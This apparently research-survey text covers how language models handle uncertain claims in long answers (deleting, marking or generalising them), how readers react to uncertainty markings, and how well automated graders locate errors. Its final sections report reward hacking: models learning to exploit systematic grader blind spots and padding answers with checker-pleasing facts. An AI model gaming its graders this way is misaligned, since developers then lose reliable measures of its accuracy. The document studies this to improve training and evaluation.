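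The table gives average counts per answer for Mistral 7B. WildHallu is a set of questions about things people have asked chatbots about. The last column gives the share of notices that are justified and about a specific detail. A notice is justified if the model answers wrongly when asked about that detail directly.

| Questions and training | Correct claims | False claims | Notices | Justified notices |
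|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Biographies, fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 77.1% |
| Biographies, both stages | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 80.7% |
| LongFact, original | 28.4 | 4.6 | – | – |
| LongFact, fine-tuning | 24.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 43.5% |
| LongFact, both stages | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 54.6% |
| WildHallu, original | 20.8 | 8.3 | – | – |
| WildHallu, fine-tuning | 21.9 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 51.1% |
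| WildHallu, both stages | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 61.8% |

In biographies, the share of stated claims that are correct rose from 38.8% to 65.4%, and for Llama 3 8B it rose from 51.9% to 71.4%. On LongFact, where most of the original model's claims were already correct, Mistral's answers lost 6.6 correct claims and 2.5 false ones. Yang and colleagues say that training preserves the total information in the answers, but their count includes the notices, which mark the model's uncertainty but give no information about the subject.

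The trained model also leaves out many more claims than it marks as missing. The average biography lost about 27 claims, counting both correct and false ones, and gained 6.3 notices. Even if each notice stands for one missing claim, the model left out about 20 claims without marking them.

The second stage improved the placement of the notices, but on LongFact nearly half of them still failed the test in the last column. Prompting the untrained Mistral to say when it was unsure did worse on LongFact, where 29.9% of its notices were justified. On biographies, prompting did almost as well as fine-tuning by this measure (76.6%) but left an average of 22.3 false claims per answer. Prompted models also tended to express doubt about broad topics such as a person's early life, while many of the trained models' justified notices were about dates.

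People who rated the answers found LoGU's most helpful when the limit on notices was 20%. They said a notice could draw attention to an essential fact that the model didn't know, such as a date of birth. With a limit of 60%, the answers became less helpful and less fluent. The raters compared these answers with the original model's and a prompted model's, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer a notice to a silent deletion of the same claim.

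### Making a doubtful claim less specific

Selective Abstraction, a method by Goren and colleagues, replaces a doubtful claim with the most specific version for which the model's confidence is high enough, as in the first section's example of a birth date. The model outputs its confidence in the original claim and in each of a series of vaguer versions, then joins the chosen versions into a text.

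To measure how much information a vague claim retains, the researchers count how many entities of the same type fit it and calculate

information = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number of that type)

A claim that fits everyone scores 0, and one that fits a single person scores 1. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39 and "born in England" about 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information.

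Suppose the database lists 100 people born on the same day as the artist, 36,500 born in the same year and 365,000 in the same decade. Her full date of birth then scores 0.72, the year 0.36 and the decade 0.22. Giving the decade keeps about 30% of the information in the full date, while deletion keeps none. These scores don't measure usefulness. The decade may be enough for a museum visitor, but it doesn't help someone filling in a form that asks for the day.

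The researchers tested the method on GPT-5.2, two sizes of gpt-oss and two of Qwen3, with 183 requests for biographies and 76 LongFact questions on 38 subjects. A program based on gpt-oss-120b searched Wikipedia for evidence on each claim. The researchers varied the threshold, plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept, and used the area under the curve as the score. A lower score means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information.

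Selective Abstraction scored better than deleting the same doubtful claims for every model on both sets of questions. It reduced the area, where smaller is better, by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for LongFact. GPT-5.2 had the largest percentage reduction on biographies, from 11.6 to 7.5. The area for gpt-oss-20b fell from 71.0 to 59.0, so on average across the thresholds, well over half of what it said was still unsupported.

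Part of the gain may come from how the score counts errors. Suppose a biography makes three claims besides the date of birth, one of them wrong, and the model is unsure of the date. Deleting the date leaves one claim in three wrong, while replacing it with the correct decade leaves one in four wrong. The added decade is useful, but it doesn't make the false claim less harmful.

The series of vaguer versions also had a smaller advantage over a single rewrite than over deletion. Selective Abstraction beat a baseline in which the model rewrote each doubtful claim once, with no restrictions on how, by only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact. For gpt-oss-120b on biographies, it did very slightly worse than this baseline.

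Goren and colleagues combine vaguer claims with a calibrated cut-off, which they choose using labelled answers to keep the share of wrong claims near a target. This target is less strict than requiring every claim in an answer to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto's general proof also covers answers that become vaguer instead of shorter, although their own program only deletes claims.

Both editing methods add work each time the model answers. Conformal factuality with repeated sampling needs five extra answers, and Selective Abstraction takes about as long as setting the model to reason for longer. LoGU avoids this extra work because the model marks uncertain parts as it writes, but it has no threshold that can be adjusted after training.

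### How people respond to marked answers

Marking relies on readers treating marked and unmarked claims differently. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who had degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model, which was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw no marking of uncertainty. The others saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on each doubtful word. Participants could also open links or search the web.

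None of the markings improved accuracy, which was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups. Word shading made people agree with the model more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without markings). People who saw scores for each step opened links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group without markings, and they also searched the web less. They may have checked less because they treated the scores as a check that someone had already done for them.

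The scores came from the model and were not selected for quality. Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often too confident when the answer is wrong. Better scores might have helped more. The three displays also differed in appearance and in their measures of confidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of marking smaller parts.

Hedges in words have worked better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied how people react when a model expresses uncertainty. According to the summary by Villavicencio and colleagues, answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites this study and another as evidence that expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and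 accuracy if they are reliable, but many of LoGU's notices on LongFact were misplaced.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. The users generally accepted low confidence in a correct answer, but said high confidence in a wrong one would destroy their trust.

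In an experiment with 5,151 people, the same researchers added confidence labels, percentages or information about sources to answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The additions had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether people would have made better decisions. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain parts made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones, so readers lost correct answers, as they do when a model abstains too often.

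### Comparing all three treatments on readers

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared deletion, marking and vagueness. They used a program to estimate how factual each part of an answer was, then showed answers to 148 people. Some versions highlighted either the less factual or the more factual parts, and others removed the less factual parts or made them vague. People trusted the answers more when the less factual parts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted, and didn't rate the removed or vague versions as lower in quality.

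This helps a developer who wants users to trust the product, but it's less clear that it helps the users. If the program removes the right parts, the remaining text deserves more trust because less of it is false. But a trust rating doesn't show whether readers realised that something was missing, or whether they would have wanted to know.

Highlighting doesn't always lower trust. In two experiments with 208 people, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred answers in which colours showed how factual every phrase was, trusted them more and found them easier to check than plain text. An earlier experiment, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), found that such marks raised trust among people who had first rated the answer as inaccurate and lowered it among those who had rated it as accurate.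 The marks may have corrected both groups, but people who give an extreme first rating often give a more moderate second one anyway, so some of the change may have nothing to do with the marks.

There is little evidence on whether people notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that researchers had altered. Although the physicians had the training to know what a message should contain, they caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, roughly the same share as for factual errors. Someone reading about an unfamiliar artist is much less likely to notice that a national prize is missing.

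### Can a silent gap mislead?

The argument for deleting an uncertain part without saying so is that every short biography leaves out nearly everything about a person's life, and readers don't take a missing date of birth to mean that nobody knows it. Statements of uncertainty also take up space, and LoGU's raters found that too many of them distracted from what the model did know. If the user never asked about prizes, "I am not sure whether she won any prizes" is of little use and may suggest that she did.

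The argument against deletion is that readers draw conclusions from some gaps. If a user asks for all the side effects of a drug and the model silently drops an uncertain one, the list implies that the drug doesn't have it. This can leave the reader with a false belief even though every statement in the answer is true. The edited answer about John Estes has the same fault, because it implies that there was only one person to describe. These methods measure the correctness only of claims that the answer contains, so they can't detect this kind of error.

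Vague statements also carry this risk, though less of it. "Born in the 1920s" may suggest that historians don't know the exact date, when only the model lacks it. When the stakes are high, Goren and colleagues recommend telling users that the method has made an answer less specific. For the artist, the model could write "She was born in the 1920s, but I'm not sure of the exact date", which gives the reader the decade and shows what to look up.

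A sensible rule would be to tell users that a fact is missing when they asked for it or when the answer looks like a complete list, and to delete silently otherwise. This rule is easier to apply when a program edits a finished answer, because the program has a record of every claim it deleted or made vague and can compare it with the question. A model trained on silently shortened answers, as in HALT's biographies, has no such record.

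## Can graders find the parts that should be left out?

Every method that edits or rewards an answer part by part relies on a grader to pick out the bad parts. The grader has to detect that something in the answer is wrong, locate it, and judge whether the rest still holds without it. For example, a biography of an artist might say that she won a national prize in 1962 and that the prize money paid for her studio. A grader might notice a conflict with a museum's records but not know whether the prize or only the year is wrong. If there was no prize, the claim about the studio has to be removed too, even though no source contradicts it.

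How well a grader can find the parts that should be left out depends on whether it can compare the answer with a reference, with a source that may cover only part of the question, or only with the question itself.

### Grading with a reference

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* trains a model on its own drafts after removing the wrong parts. Llama 3 405B finds these parts by comparing each draft with a reference. To test this grader, the researchers hand-labelled every part of 300 Llama 3 70B answers in each of four domains.

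| Domain | Parts per answer | Average error | Error as a share of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 9.58 claims | 0.27 | 2.8% |
| Mathematics | 5.54 steps | 0.63 | 11.4% |
| Medicine | 5.26 sentences | 0.41 | 7.8% |
| Code | 7.85 lines | 1.14 | 14.5% |

In biographies, the error is the number of claims the grader mislabeled as true or false. In the other domains, it is the number of steps between the first step the grader marked wrong and the first one marked wrong in the human labels. An average of 0.63 steps could mean that the grader is often off by one, or that it is usually exact and occasionally misses by the length of the solution. The average also doesn't show whether cuts come too late, which leaves errors in the training answer, or too early, which removes correct steps.

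A grader that gives everything the same label provides a baseline for these figures. About 31% of the claims in Llama 3 70B's draft biographies were correct, so a grader that rejected every claim would misjudge about 3 per biography, 11 times as many as Llama 3 405B. In medicine, about 84% of the draft was correct, so a grader that accepted every answer in full would mislabel about 0.84 sentences per answer, only twice as many as Llama 3 405B. Given a reference, Llama 3 405B is very good at checking independent claims but much less good at finding where a medical explanation first goes wrong.

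Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, use a stricter procedure for proofs. GPT-5.6 Luna reviews each proof eight times with access to a reference, and the proof passes only if no review finds a substantive error. This catches more errors but also rejects more sound proofs. If each review independently had a 3% chance of wrongly faulting a sound proof, eight reviews would reject 22% of sound proofs. In practice, reviews by the same model are not independent, so an error the model can't detect may pass all eight.

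### Grading against a source that covers part of the question

A student asks an admissions assistant whether her overseas degree qualifies, what English test score she needs, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the degree and the test. A good partial answer uses that material to answer the first two questions and leaves the third unanswered, so the grader has to check the claims and also recognise that the omission is correct.

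*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study of this situation. Mohammadi, an independent researcher, wrote all the cases himself. The five scenarios cover UK immigration, international education and software tools, and each has a three-part question. He ran each scenario with six versions of the reference material: three cover a single part each, one covers parts one and two, one covers parts one and three, and one covers everything. The resulting 30 cases contain 50 parts that the material covers and 40 that it doesn't.

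Many of the incomplete versions make it easy for the model to draw an unsupported conclusion. One includes the facts that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care, but leaves out what the surcharge pays for. The model could conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

A judge model reads the material, the question and the response, and gives each part one of six verdicts.

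| Does the material cover this part? | What the model did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answered from the material only | Correct answer |
| Yes | Answered, but added an unsupported claim | Answer plus claim |
| Yes | Did not answer | Unnecessary withholding |
| No | Made no claim | Correct withholding |
| No | Made a claim | Unsupported claim |
| Either | Declined on safety or policy grounds | Refusal |

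Silence and "I don't know" both count as withholding, but "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as a claim. An added claim counts as unsupported even if it is true, and so does a strengthened one, as when "may" becomes "will". Refusals have their own verdict because otherwise a model would look more careful just by refusing more.

Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. He took five samples per case instead of relying on single runs with the randomness turned off, because in earlier tests one case gave the same verdicts in nine of ten runs one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. In the first condition, each model received the material with no guidance on how to use it. The second condition added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say so when it did not cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also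 the judge.

| Share of parts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts withheld unnecessarily | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Both models could hold back when told to, so most of the gap-filling came from the missing instruction. With the instruction, Llama also withheld 7% of the parts it could have answered. Most of the remaining gap-filling answers overstated the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and a statement that many job sites prohibit bots became an unqualified "no".

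To check the judge, Mohammadi then labeled three random samples himself, each with ten responses (30 parts), without first looking at the judge's verdicts. The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Round | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before "answer plus claim" existed | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
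| 2, with the new verdict | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3, with clearer rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3, same rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Agreement was high in the first round because the task was easier. The two disagreements in that round both involved an answer with an extra claim attached, a case the rules did not yet define. Agreement fell sharply once the judge had to separate "answered" from "answered and slightly strengthened". Of the 12 disagreements in the second round, Mohammadi attributes five to mistakes in his own labels, three to clear misses by the judge and four to borderline cases.

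Agreement on 20 of only 30 parts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a half to four fifths, so the third round can't show which judge is better. Mohammadi also wrote the rules he applied, and no one else has labelled the same parts.

The pilot's result depended on which model judged the answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, it scored its own answers given without the instruction as handling 54% of parts correctly, compared with 44% for Llama's. The 95% interval for the difference was 1 to 19 percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32%, with an interval of −11 to 8 points, so there was no clear difference between the models.

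The new judge also found many more added claims. For answers written with the instruction, switching from the first judge to the new one raised the share of added claims from 2% to 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The first judge may have favoured its own answers, since without the instruction the switch raised the share more for Haiku (25% to 56%) than for Llama (26% to 41%). But the first judge was more lenient towards both models, and the two write differently, so the data can't show whether it favoured its own answers. Both judges also belong to the same model family.

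RAGAS, a standard tool that measures the share of an answer's statements that the source supports, did badly on this task. Mohammadi used 20 of the hand-labelled responses to test whether each method could detect unsupported claims. His judge matched his labels on 19 and RAGAS on 15. But RAGAS flagged all 20, including the five he considered clean, so it did no better than a rule that flags every response. It counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the source doesn't contain that sentence. Using RAGAS as a training reward would therefore penalise the notices about missing information that a partial answer needs.

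### How far do people agree?

A grader can't be expected to match human labels more closely than people match each other. People agree well when they judge whole answers. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two people independently judged whether short answers to factual questions were hallucinated, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.81. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators had verified answers and supporting evidence, and their kappa ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the answers of 17 models.

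Finer judgements are harder. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) had people label each sentence by whether a source supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it, with a further label for supplementary sentences. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two of them agreed. The researchers suspect the long source documents made the task unusually difficult.

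In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people judged which of 17 types of error occurred in records of AI agents' work. They agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, but most types of error don't occur in most records, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.47. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.54. So a grader that reaches "human level" on a question like this may still be unreliable.

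These studies used different tasks, so the lower agreement on error types than on whole answers is only suggestive. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) measures annotators' agreement within a single dataset of image descriptions on whether a hallucination is present, what type it is, and which words it covers. Agreement on one of these questions is higher when the comparison includes only cases where annotators already agree on another. A low score for locating errors may therefore reflect disagreement about whether there was an error at all.

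*JuICE* (2026) tests how well models find cultural and linguistic mistakes. Two native speakers and two language models each marked the wrong words in a response, and the dataset includes only the marks that every human validator accepted. This filter produces cleaner labels, but it probably removes many subtle errors, which are the ones a grader of partial answers most needs to find.

Human labels may also miss errors that a model finds. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed the cases where language models had disagreed with the original annotators. The reviewers mostly sided with the models, especially when a model had explained its reasoning and quoted the words at fault. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but a detailed explanation can also persuade a reader who would have decided differently without it.

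### Locating false spans

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked the false or unsupported words in responses. They include RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries based on supplied documents, and Mu-SHROOM, which contains short answers to open questions. The benchmark has 6,461 responses across six tasks, including biographies and translation. GPT-5 retrieved source texts for the tasks that lacked them, so most graders could check responses against a source but had no list of the correct claims.

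The main score is F1 on the marked words, which falls if a grader flags too many or too few. A second score counts a sentence as wrong if any word in it is marked.

| Grader | Words, all tasks | Sentences, all tasks | Words, biographies | Sentences, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, with a prompt | 0.498 | 0.691 | 0.525 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.638 | 0.354 | 0.533 |
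| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.198 | 0.342 |
| MiniCheck, checks whole sentences | – | 0.632 | – | 0.777 |

In biographies, GPT-5-mini was much better at finding the sentence that contained an error than at finding the wrong words. This matters more for methods such as BALTO, which penalises only the wrong words, than for methods that remove whole claims.

The trained graders do well mainly on data like their own. Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth scored 0.835 on summaries from that dataset, but 0.323 and 0.357 on summaries from two others. Errors are rare in its training data, and it flagged few words wherever it was tested. PsiloQA, another trained grader, had errors in 96% of its training examples. It scored only 0.072 on questions from RAGTruth because it flagged so much correct text. How much a trained grader flags can therefore depend as much on its training data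 as on the answer it is grading.

Letting a model reason before it marked anything raised the overall word-level score in all three models tested this way. Qwen3 4B's overall score rose from 0.298 to 0.442, partly because it flagged fewer words in responses that had no errors, but its score for biographies fell from 0.362 to 0.328.

Huang and Lane also checked whether GPT-5-mini's errors came from missing false spans or from misplacing their edges. It flagged at least one word in 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that humans had marked, or 74.9%. When it marked too much, it included an average of 23 extra words, and when it marked too little, it missed an average of 31. In a biography, 23 extra words could easily include a true claim or two, which a program that deleted the flagged text would also remove.

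They then had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely. It classified 64% as mistakes by the human annotators. If that is right, GPT-5-mini missed only about 11% of the real errors. But both models come from OpenAI and may overlook the same errors, and nobody checked the classification by hand. Overgeneralisation was the largest group among the remaining misses, at 14% of the total. The strengthened answers in Mohammadi's pilot had the same kind of fault.

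### Locating the first wrong step

In a chain of reasoning, the grader has to find the step at which the answer should stop. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 graders on solutions to recent mathematics competition problems, most of which have no short final answer that a program could check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which have 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps, using the official solutions as a guide, and reviewers checked the labels three times.

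The table shows the average of a grader's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones. A grader that accepted everything would score 50 in each column.

| Grader | Whole solution | Each step | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 70.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.9 | 78.1 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 83.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0 | 54.3 | 49.4 |

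A grader can correctly reject a solution for the wrong reason, for example by objecting to step six when the error is in step three. That counts as correct in the first column but not in the last. The gap between the two scores can be large, as it is for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second average in the results implies that when Pandit and colleagues asked it for the first error, it found the exact step in about 52% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in about 48% of the sound ones.

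Weaker graders made the opposite mistake and marked nearly every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in about 1% of the flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, scored 37.3 here, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test of finding the first error. The problems here are harder and the standard is stricter, because a step also fails if it relies on a result without properly justifying it.

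*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that graders of tool-using agents were similarly lenient. Even the strongest models marked too many steps as correct, and models trained to score steps had trouble telling harmless steps from wrong ones.

Newer models do better, at least on easier tests. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly in 100 artificial chains of seven to ten steps, and found the first wrong step in 82.5% of the chains. The second figure is lower because the grader has to judge the first wrong step and every step before it correctly. If its mistakes were independent, a grader that is right about 94.1% of steps would judge five in a row correctly 74% of the time.

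A human inspector accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's choice of the first wrong step in 93.9% of 180 cases, according to *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026). But the inspector saw the model's choice first and then looked for earlier errors. An inspector who hadn't seen it might have chosen a different step more often, so the figure probably overstates how well the model agrees with human judgment.

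Even a careful grader may flag the wrong step, because an error can show up later than it was made. Suppose a proof begins by assuming that a sequence always increases, which sounds reasonable but isn't given. The next three steps follow from this assumption, and the fifth contradicts the problem. A grader that checks only whether each step follows from the ones before may accept the first four and reject the fifth. If a developer then cuts the proof from the fifth step on, the bad assumption stays in the training answer.

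Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, try to prevent this by also checking whether each step can support the next one. When a step passes the backward check but fails this forward one, their method splits it and the following step into smaller pieces, checks again, and then compares the earlier steps as possible sources of the problem. They prove that adding the forward check never delays the first warning, which follows directly from the definitions because a second check can only add warnings, and that it sometimes makes the first warning come earlier. They also report better results than existing methods on several kinds of reasoning, including medical questions.

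### Translation errors as a comparison

Researchers in machine translation have marked and classified errors within sentences for years. The grader sees the original sentence and its translation, but no reference translation, and has to mark the wrong words. This resembles checking a biography without a source, except that the original sentence determines what the translation should mean.

In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a system that gives a language model a list of error types suited to each sentence. With Qwen3 8B, it reached an F1 of 33.8% on Chinese-to-English translations from a 2023 shared test, higher than the earlier systems in the comparison. It found close to 70% of the words marked as errors, which, given that F1, means only about 22% of the words it flagged were in a marked error. Longer lists of error types helped the model find more errors but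 also led to more false alarms. Some of these may be matters of taste, because a sentence can have several acceptable translations.

*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that won a competition on translations involving Arabic dialects. GPT-5.5 proposes the errors, and a small model trained on marked translations adjusts where each one starts and ends. These two components had more trouble finding errors than identifying their type. In a test on 1,263 translations with 2,240 marked errors, they missed 772 errors (34%) completely, and 1,773 of their own 3,241 marks (55%) did not touch any marked error. When a mark did match an error, it had the right type about 75% of the time.

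The way a test scores overlap can hide this. Marking the whole translation as an error of the most common type scored 0.369 on a development set, where the organisers' baseline scored 0.261. On the hidden test set, the winning system scored 0.498. Small differences at the edges of the marked text also lower the score a lot. In one example, the overlap score fell from 1 to 0.57 when the system marked a neighbouring word as well as the right one.

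Alamr and colleagues also tried to improve the winning entry by combining systems. Extending its marks to regions that at least two other systems had flagged lowered the score slightly, to 0.495, and choosing the marks closest to the consensus of 11 systems lowered it to 0.490. Agreement between systems gave some indication of which marks were correct, but too little to filter them on its own. It also couldn't help with errors that every system had missed. In one sentence, the only error was a small connecting word from the wrong dialect, and no system had flagged it.

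Graders of other kinds of answers can also make the same errors as each other. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many communities, compared two language-model judges with human annotators. Each judge agreed with the annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10 answers in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same answer only about once, but at this rate of overlap it would happen about seven times. Requiring both judges to agree would therefore remove far fewer errors than a developer might expect.

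The shared errors also varied with the model that wrote the answer. The judges together accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. Individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid alternative answers, compared with about 5% of those that people had labelled simply correct. A true claim in unusual wording may therefore be more likely to be deleted than the average error rate suggests.

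### Does the rest stand without the wrong part?

Most tests of graders don't measure this, because they define errors in a way that doesn't require the grader to work out which later steps depend on a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of a single step after an error as ill-defined, because later steps inherit the error. It therefore labels the whole solution up to each point, and the label stays "wrong" after the first error. Pandit and colleagues also count any step that builds on a mistake as wrong, and HALT discards everything after the first error.

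The rule is safe for a proof in which every line uses the one before, but it discards correct work in other cases. A student might ask a model for the area and perimeter of a rectangle. If the model gets the area wrong and then calculates the perimeter directly from the sides, the perimeter is still right.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the rest of a proof is valid despite an error. Its expert annotators distinguish fatal errors, which prevent the proof from reaching its conclusion, from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix without changing the main argument. They record the first fatal error and any recoverable ones before it. A grader that learned this distinction could keep checking a proof after a recoverable error. But the annotators don't have to mark errors after the first fatal one, so the labels can't show whether any later part is still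 valid.

Biographies have the same problem in a milder form. A grader that checks each claim separately against the artist's Wikipedia article might delete the claim that the artist won a prize but keep the sentence about the prize money. HALT reduces this problem by listing one fact per line, and Mohammadi chose questions whose three parts rest on different knowledge, so each part can stand alone. He notes that harder cases would need answers that combine two pieces of the material. To test this ability directly, researchers could delete the parts a grader flagged and ask people whether the remaining text was still true and made sense.

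## What do grading errors do to the model trained on them?

A model learns from all of the grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the grader accepts many false claims, doubtful claims earn more reward than they should and the model says too much. If the grader rejects many true claims, the model says too little.

### How errors move the threshold

Suppose that a claim the grader accepts earns b points, one it rejects costs c, and one the model leaves out earns nothing. Stating a claim then pays when the grader's chance of accepting it is above t = c/(b + c). With a perfect grader, that chance is p, the probability that the claim is true. Now suppose the grader catches a share s of false claims and wrongly rejects a share f of true ones. It accepts a claim with probability

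p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)

This is above t when

p > (t + s − 1)/(s − f)

provided that s is larger than f. The table applies this to the artist's biography, with 1 point for an accepted claim and a penalty of 3 for a rejected one, so that t is 0.75.

| False claims caught (s) | True claims rejected (f) | Actual threshold | Claims that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.75 | Profession, birthplace |
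| 60% | 5% | 0.64 | Profession, birthplace, Paris |
| 90% | 20% | 0.93 | Profession |
| 25% | 5% | 0 | All four |

The grader in the second row gives the claim about Paris 0.14 points on average in training, whereas a perfect grader would give it −0.2. If s is 0.25 or less, even a claim that is certainly false scores at least as well as saying nothing. The model does best by saying nothing if f is above 0.25, because then even a claim that is certainly true loses points.

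Graders of long answers can easily make errors this large. GPT-5-mini detected about 75% of the false spans in SHAM-Bench. A grader with that detection rate would lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.67 even if it never rejected a true claim.

The two errors cancel when (1 − s)/f equals c/b. With a penalty of 3, a grader that misses 15% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones leaves the threshold at 0.75. Higher penalties make false rejections more harmful. With a penalty of 9, t is 0.9, and a grader that rejects just over 10% of true claims makes silence the best policy.

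Random grading errors affect a model's decision to abstain more than its choice between a right and a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect graders, explains that when training compares answers within a group, random errors multiply the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by s − f. Right answers still score higher on average, so training moves in the same direction but more slowly. But the reward for abstaining is fixed, so errors that raise or lower the average reward for answering affect whether answering earns more than abstaining.

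*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested random errors by training Qwen2.5 3B on about 10,000 programming problems and reversing the grader's verdicts at set rates. According to the summary in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), such errors change how long training takes but not its final result, as long as s is above f. The rewards in that experiment had no separate value for abstaining, so the result doesn't show that the same errors would leave a model's level of caution unchanged.

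### Errors that a model can learn

The formula assumes that s and f are the same for every claim. But a grader may catch 95% of false dates and only 25% of false statements about an artist's influences, which sources rarely contradict. If dates make up 80% of the false claims, the grader catches 81% of all false claims. But with t at 0.75, a claim about influences never loses points on average, however unlikely it is to be true, so training can make such claims more common. If claims about influences come to make up 80% of the false claims, the same grader catches only 39%.

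*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a simple task in which the model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the grader checks only the last pair. There are four possible pairs, so the grader rejects about 75% of random guesses. Once a model learns to work out the last pair and guess the rest, the grader rejects none of its wrong answers. Testing the grader before training would not have revealed this.

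*Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can learn to trigger a grading error only if the error is systematic and the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. *Wrong the Same Way* cites mixed evidence on how much this matters. In one comparison of weak and strong software tests, a trained model's wrong programs were ones the original model already wrote. Other studies found that training greatly amplified exploitation that had been rare at first.

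### What happened in training runs

There are clear cases of models exploiting the reward for long factual answers, though mostly with true statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded a model only for correctness, and it padded its answers with irrelevant facts. Their claim checker, VeriScore, could have judged every one of those facts correctly.

It is harder to tell whether their model also learned to state falsehoods that VeriScore accepts. For the final evaluation, they used the original VeriScore instead of their faster version, and GPT-4o instead of Llama 3.1 8B to judge quality. But both versions of VeriScore work the same way, so they may miss the same falsehoods. Because of the cost, which Min and colleagues had estimated at about $4 per answer, the researchers did not have people check the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have adapted to the checker's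 quirks.

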